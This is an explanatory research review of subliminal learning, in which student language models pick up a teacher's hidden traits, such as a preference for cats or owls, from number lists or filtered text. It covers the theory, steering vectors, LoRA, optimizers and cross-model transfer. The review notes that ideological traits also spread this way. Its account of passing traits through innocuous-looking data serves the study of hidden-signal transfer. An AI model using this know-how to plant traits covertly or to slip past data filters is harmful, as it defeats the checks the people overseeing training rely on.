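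For squared error, the argument takes only a few lines. Let θ be the student's weights, and suppose that a little training has changed the teacher's weights from θ to θ + εΔ. Here Δ is the direction of the change and ε is a small positive number. Let f be the list of all the model's outputs on the transfer set, and let J be the derivative of f with respect to the weights, so that J shows how much each output changes when each weight does. The teacher's outputs are then

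$$f(\theta + \varepsilon\Delta) \approx f(\theta) + \varepsilon J\Delta$$

The student trains to minimize half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start, the gradient of this penalty is −εJᵀJΔ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the student's weights by

$$s = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$$

The product of this step with Δ tells us whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

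$$\Delta^\top s = \eta\varepsilon\,(J\Delta)^\top(J\Delta) = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. The product is zero only if, to this level of approximation, the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for those inputs.

Moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't always strengthen the trait. Suppose, though, that the teacher acquired the trait through a single small step of gradient descent on some penalty T, which falls as the trait gets stronger. Then Δ = −∇T, and the student's step changes T by about −ηε‖JΔ‖². This is never positive, so training on numbers either strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

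A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at zero, shows how the argument works and how it can fail. Its number score is w₁ + w₂, and its owl score is w₂. The student trains only to match the teacher's number score.

| Teacher's change to (w₁, w₂) | Change in teacher's number score | Student's number score | Direction of student's first step | Student's owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +1 | w₁ + w₂ | (1, 1) | Rises |
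| (−2, 1) | −1 | w₁ + w₂ | (−1, −1) | Falls |
| (0, 1) | +1 | w₁ − w₂ | (1, −1) | Falls |

In the first row, a student that trains until it matches the number score ends at (½, ½), with half of the teacher's preference for owls. In the second row, the teacher has also changed in a way unrelated to owls. The student still moves in the teacher's general direction, since the product of its step with Δ is 2 − 1 = 1, but its owl score goes down. The student in the last row has different internal connections, as a model with another initialization would, and the same training signal moves its owl score away from the teacher's.

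Soft labels work in much the same way. With a cross-entropy penalty, the squared length is replaced by the variance of the teacher's logit changes under the model's own probabilities, and this variance can't be negative either. Hard labels sampled from the teacher at temperature 1 give the same gradient on average, with added noise.

The guarantee covers one small step of ordinary gradient descent from shared weights. As training continues, J changes and later steps may point in other directions. Adam, the optimizer that most developers use, rescales the step separately for each weight, which can make the product negative. A teacher that differs from the student only in having a system prompt has the same weights, so Δ is zero. The argument applies to such a teacher only if the prompt acts like a small change in the weights.

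### A direction in the student's activations

Blank and colleagues found that the prompt does act much like this. They explain it using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Adding the same vector on every input is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, which is one of the model's weights.

They computed one vector for the teacher and one for the student. If h is the model's activations at some layer and x is a request for numbers, the two vectors are the averages over many requests of

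$$v_{\text{teacher}}:\; h_{\text{original}}(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)$$

$$v_{\text{student}}:\; h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)$$

One vector measures how the system prompt changes the original model, and another measures how training changes the student. The cosine of the angle between them rose steadily as the student trained. It stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers that the teacher wrote with a neutral prompt.

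Alignment alone doesn't show that the vectors cause the preference, so the researchers added and removed them:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student's vector to the original model | The model expressed the trait significantly more often |
| Reset the trained student's activations along its vector to the original model's values | More than half of the effect disappeared |
| Remove the teacher's vector while it writes numbers, but keep its prompt | New students acquired almost none of the trait |
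| Add the teacher's vector while it writes numbers, with no trait prompt | New students acquired the trait |

The vectors also help predict which traits students will acquire. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the original model named the animal when they added the teacher's vector, and how often a trained student named it. In Qwen, the two rates had a correlation of 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference. Peacocks were a partial exception, because the vector worked well but students needed ten epochs of training instead of two.

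Tang and colleagues also found a strong correlation of this kind in their own, much smaller models, but they could no longer detect it after controlling for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. A vector that works well may therefore partly reflect a strongly biased teacher.

Blank and colleagues use the vectors to explain how training on numbers can give a student a preference for cats. Adding a "cat" vector to a model changes how it talks about animals and slightly changes which digits it picks in lists of numbers. The student learns the vector because it helps predict those digits, and the vector also changes how the student talks about animals. In their experiments, students learned even random vectors from teachers steered with them, but a student's behaviour changed noticeably only if adding the vector directly also had a noticeable effect.

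This explanation would also account for why traits are hard to transfer between models. The effect of a "cat" vector on digits is probably an accident of one model's weights. When the researchers took vectors from OLMo-3-7B, another open model, and added them to OLMo itself, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a biased Qwen had written.

The tests are direct evidence that a student can come to share an internal feature with its teacher. Because the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the same direction can mean the same thing in both, which avoids a difficulty in comparing image classifiers. But the student probably had the relevant direction from the start. As in the on-policy distillation studied by Yu and colleagues, training changes how the student uses a feature and needn't teach it a new one.

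In Qwen, a single vector doesn't fully explain the preference for cats, since adding the student's vector reproduced only part of the preference and removing it left some in place. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree more sharply with the single-vector explanation. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared students of teachers biased with a steering vector to students of teachers biased with a prompt. Students of the steered teachers closely imitated the teacher's vector, at the same layer where the researchers had added it, but students of the prompted teachers didn't, even when they acquired a preference at least as strong.

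Part of this disagreement may come from measurement. Hadley and Gultepe built their comparison vector from requests such as "Tell me about" a given animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the effect of the system prompt. A student could match the second vector without matching the first. But that wouldn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe failed when they tried to train a steering vector directly on numbers from a prompted teacher.

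A third study supports the account by Blank and colleagues for a different Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from prompted teachers and found that the students' representations of unrelated pictures had shifted towards the teacher's trait. They then computed one constant vector from the student's changes on text. Adding it to the original model shifted the picture representations about twice as far as training had. A single direction therefore seems to explain much of the effect in Qwen models, but the evidence for other models is mixed.

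### Entangled tokens, divergence tokens and noise

In other accounts, the signal is in the numbers themselves. Zur and colleagues proposed that it comes from entangled tokens. Because a language model computes all its logits from a much smaller number of activations, it can't raise one logit without changing others. If raising "owl" also raises "087", a teacher that prefers owls will write "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" will also become more likely to write "owl".

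Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning still occurred when students trained only on tokens without such links. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. Hiding these positions from the student during training removed most or all of the effect.

Divergence tokens show where the information is, but they don't explain why learning the right digit should make a model say "owl". The steering-vector account is a proposed explanation for this step, so the two are compatible. Entangled tokens are an alternative explanation. Blank and colleagues also object that a simple link between tokens should make the student say "cat" more often in any answer, but their students never said "cat" when asked for their least favourite animal.

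Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several of these explanations on the same data. They trained a student for each of 30 traits, such as favourite colours, and measured how much its probability for all 30 answers had changed. They then checked how well different measures predicted these 900 changes. The ranges below cover 12 settings with Qwen2.5, in which the students trained on numbers or other unrelated tokens:

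| Measure | Correlation with actual transfer |
|---|---|
| Effect of the teacher's steering vector on each answer | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| Similarity between two traits' effects on the teacher's choice of tokens | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Two measures based on entangled tokens | −0.13 to 0.44 |

Entangled tokens did worst, though they might do better if entanglement were measured differently. The second measure doesn't require access to the model's activations, and it did nearly as well as steering in some settings.

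The links between animals and digits could be meaningful, as with cats and the number 9, or they could be accidents of a particular network. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should weaken meaningful links but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

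The result favours accidental links as the explanation but isn't conclusive, because noise may also have made the models' digit predictions less certain, which would make them easier for a system prompt to influence.

Accidental links can arise from superposition, the overlap between a network's internal features. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) suggests that some features for numbers overlap with features for liking an animal. In two toy models, suppressing superposition also suppressed subliminal learning. The evidence from a real language model was weaker. Training on the teacher's numbers activated new features, but these were no more likely to concern animals than the new features activated by training on ordinary numbers.

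Researchers also disagree about whether the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues describe two groups that shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its replies. This greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, so the signal seemed to lie in the sequences.

Tang and colleagues got a different result with Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights and no training as a chat assistant. They counted how often the biased teacher used each number at the start of its replies. They then replaced every number in the unbiased model's replies with one drawn at random in proportion to these counts. Students trained on the altered replies still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models with about a billion weights.

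Much of the signal in Pythia must therefore lie in how often the teacher uses each number. A person with both sets of replies could find this difference by counting the numbers. The larger chat models seem to depend more on the order of the numbers.

### What the student picks up

A teacher that hates cats can produce a student that loves them. Amjith and colleagues gave some teachers a prompt to hate a trait instead of loving it, and then asked the students about both. The figures are the share of answers that named a cat:

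| Model | "What animal do you love?" | "What animal do you hate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of teachers that love cats | 42% | 0% |
| Students of teachers that hate cats | 39% | 20% |

The 20% is an average over three students. One named a cat in 60% of its answers, and the other two almost never did. These students seem to have learned mainly that cats were important, and then named cats when asked about an animal they loved.

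For some traits, students do acquire the teacher's attitude. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%.

A student can also gain a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. In one of Zhao and Zhong's examples, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56.4% a trait from the same group did, such as another shade of the same hue. Experiments that test only for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss much of what a student has learned.

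The change can also affect images. Amjith and colleagues used a model that also serves as the text encoder of an image generator, which converts a written request into the activations from which the generator makes a picture. They replaced the encoder with a student trained only on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats. For the request "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points. Students with a preference for a colour or art style hardly changed the pictures, even though their internal representations had shifted.

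### Low-rank fine-tuning and context

Nearly all of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to train a large model. Instead of changing a whole matrix of weights W₀, LoRA leaves it fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only A and B. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the change. If W₀ is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 16,000.

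Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. In their experiments, transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and then fell again. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tried.

The effect also depended on the text around the numbers. The standard setup trains Qwen with its default system prompt, which says that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. Nief and colleagues changed this prompt in training, in testing or in both. For a teacher that loved wolves, these are the shares of answers that named a wolf, at the rank that worked best for each training prompt:

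| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (rank 32) | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT (rank 8) | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |
| Empty (rank 8) | 1.6% | 18.0% | 19.9% |

The 12.9% and 19.9% in the first row are above the 8.9% baseline that Nief and colleagues give for the original model, but little or none of the preference may have carried over. When the prompts don't match, the figures within each column are nearly the same whichever prompt the student trained with, so they probably reflect the effect of the test prompt on the answers.

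The effect depended on the tokens that appeared in both training and testing. The researchers recovered most of the preference when they applied the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and very little when they applied them everywhere else. In students trained with an empty prompt, the effect depended instead on the fixed markers that open each turn of a conversation.

The derivation for shared weights helps explain this. If J′ is the derivative of the outputs for a new question, the student's first step changes those outputs by ηεJ′JᵀJΔ. The size of the change depends on J′Jᵀ, which measures how much the new question and the training inputs rely on the same weights in the same way. Starting both with the same tokens would increase this overlap. The student's weights can therefore contain a preference that doesn't show up in a test with a different prompt.

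The effect has been found without LoRA, contrary to the claim that LoRA is required. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) reports transfer at every rank and with full fine-tuning after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. Tang and colleagues also found it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M.

Their result also bears on a dispute about optimizers. Blank and colleagues found that students acquired a trait with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every weight. They traced the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients overwhelmed the weaker signal along the teacher's vector in the SGD steps. Adam prevents this by scaling down the steps for those weights.

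Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with plain SGD, including with full fine-tuning, but they needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. Nief and colleagues had also found that SGD could work when tuned, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.

So the effect requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, and calling it an "artifact" is too strong. Both methods do seem to make it much easier to get in chat models at ordinary settings. The theory most directly covers plain SGD on all the weights, so it would have been strange if that never worked.

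### Traits that are in the data but that students don't learn

When a student fails to acquire a trait, either the numbers contain too little information about it or training doesn't extract that information. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) separated these possibilities in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* by trying to recover the teacher's system prompt from its numbers.

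Let p(y | x, s) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to request x under system prompt s, and let s\* be the teacher's prompt. Averaged over the teacher's replies, the penalty for predicting them with some other prompt s is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for the teacher's own prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt, so with unlimited data the teacher's own prompt would fit best. Even labels that look meaningless can therefore identify a teacher's prompt, much as soft labels let GPT-2 students recover classes that their teacher had memorized.

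Finding that prompt is difficult because there are too many possible texts to try. Hu and colleagues first replaced the system prompt with a list of adjustable numbers and trained those numbers to predict the teacher's replies. They then asked the model to repeat its system prompt in words, building up the answer sentence by sentence and keeping the versions that best predicted the replies.

The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. For one set of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, the prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven standard prompt-search methods never named the animal, and another named it in 7 of 20 attempts.

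The method also worked on some sets of numbers that had not changed a student's preferences. In these cases the data contained the trait, but the student's training had failed to pass it on. Hu and colleagues then either added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the table that converts tokens into activations. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in models that had shown no sign of it before. Stanton and colleagues had similarly found that training image classifiers often missed a solution that would have matched the teacher.

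### Teachers and students with different initializations

Tang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether teacher and student must start from the same weights. They used several versions of Pythia-160M that differed in initialization, in the order of their original training data, or in both. The models in one published set were supposed to have different initializations but didn't, so the researchers trained two new ones.

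The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, which changed the teacher's weights. They then trained students on the teacher's numbers, and control students on numbers from the unbiased model, and measured the probability that the students gave to that animal in similar sentences.

The researchers varied the training settings widely, and many runs showed no effect. They therefore counted the students whose probability for the animal was higher than that of every control, and measured the size of the increase among those:

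| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among these | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
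| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points | 50.2 points |
| OLMo, different initialization and data | 37% | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

A shared initialization is therefore not necessary. With both initialization and data order different, 5,010 students beat every control. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, the number would have exceeded 586 only about 5% of the time. But the effect is usually tiny: the median of 0.8 points excludes the 81% of runs that didn't beat every control, so a typical run would show even less. In Pythia, some of the strongest cross-model results also came after long training that made the students worse at modelling ordinary text.

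The theory doesn't predict what happens between models with different initializations, so a small effect doesn't contradict it. Some of this transfer could come from meaningful links that both models learned from similar data, such as the link between cats and 9, but nobody has shown that it does.

Pairing models from different stages of their original training showed that passing on a trait and picking one up are partly separate abilities. One intermediate version of Pythia-160M, for example, was a better teacher than student. Tang and colleagues could predict 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out Pythia pairs by treating each transfer as the product of the teacher's strength and the student's strength, adjusted for how close together the two versions were in training. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show which of the two models is responsible.

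Traits seem to pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how normal-looking text passed on positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between different families of models. Such text can carry a trait in its choice of topics and words, which another model could learn from even if the two models had no accidental similarities. A trait passed on through prose is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden signal than one passed on through a list of numbers.

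### Soft labels in language models

The difference between similar and dissimilar models nearly disappeared when Tang and colleagues used soft labels. They trained each teacher on about 8,000 invented documents that mentioned in passing how popular bears were. They then trained the student by on-policy distillation on its own continuations of ordinary documents, excluding any continuation that mentioned animals.

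Students became more likely to name bears whether or not they shared the teacher's initialization, and the preference did not transfer consistently better between identical models. It also transferred between models of different sizes and families in 26 of 30 pairs. A few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

This is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the soft labels themselves contained the trait. Even when the text was about something else and the word "bear" had been filtered out, the teacher gave "bear" a probability at every position, and the student trained to match it. Words related to bears were among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were among the original model's.

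To find out how much this mattered, Tang and colleagues limited the training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out 43 tokens for animal names. Transfer between identical models fell sharply but stayed above the control level. In the same kind of test, there was almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

Zhao and Zhong trained students to match the teacher's probabilities only for numbers or other unrelated tokens, which excluded the names of the traits. The students still acquired the teacher's trait or related ones. The teacher and student always started from the same model.
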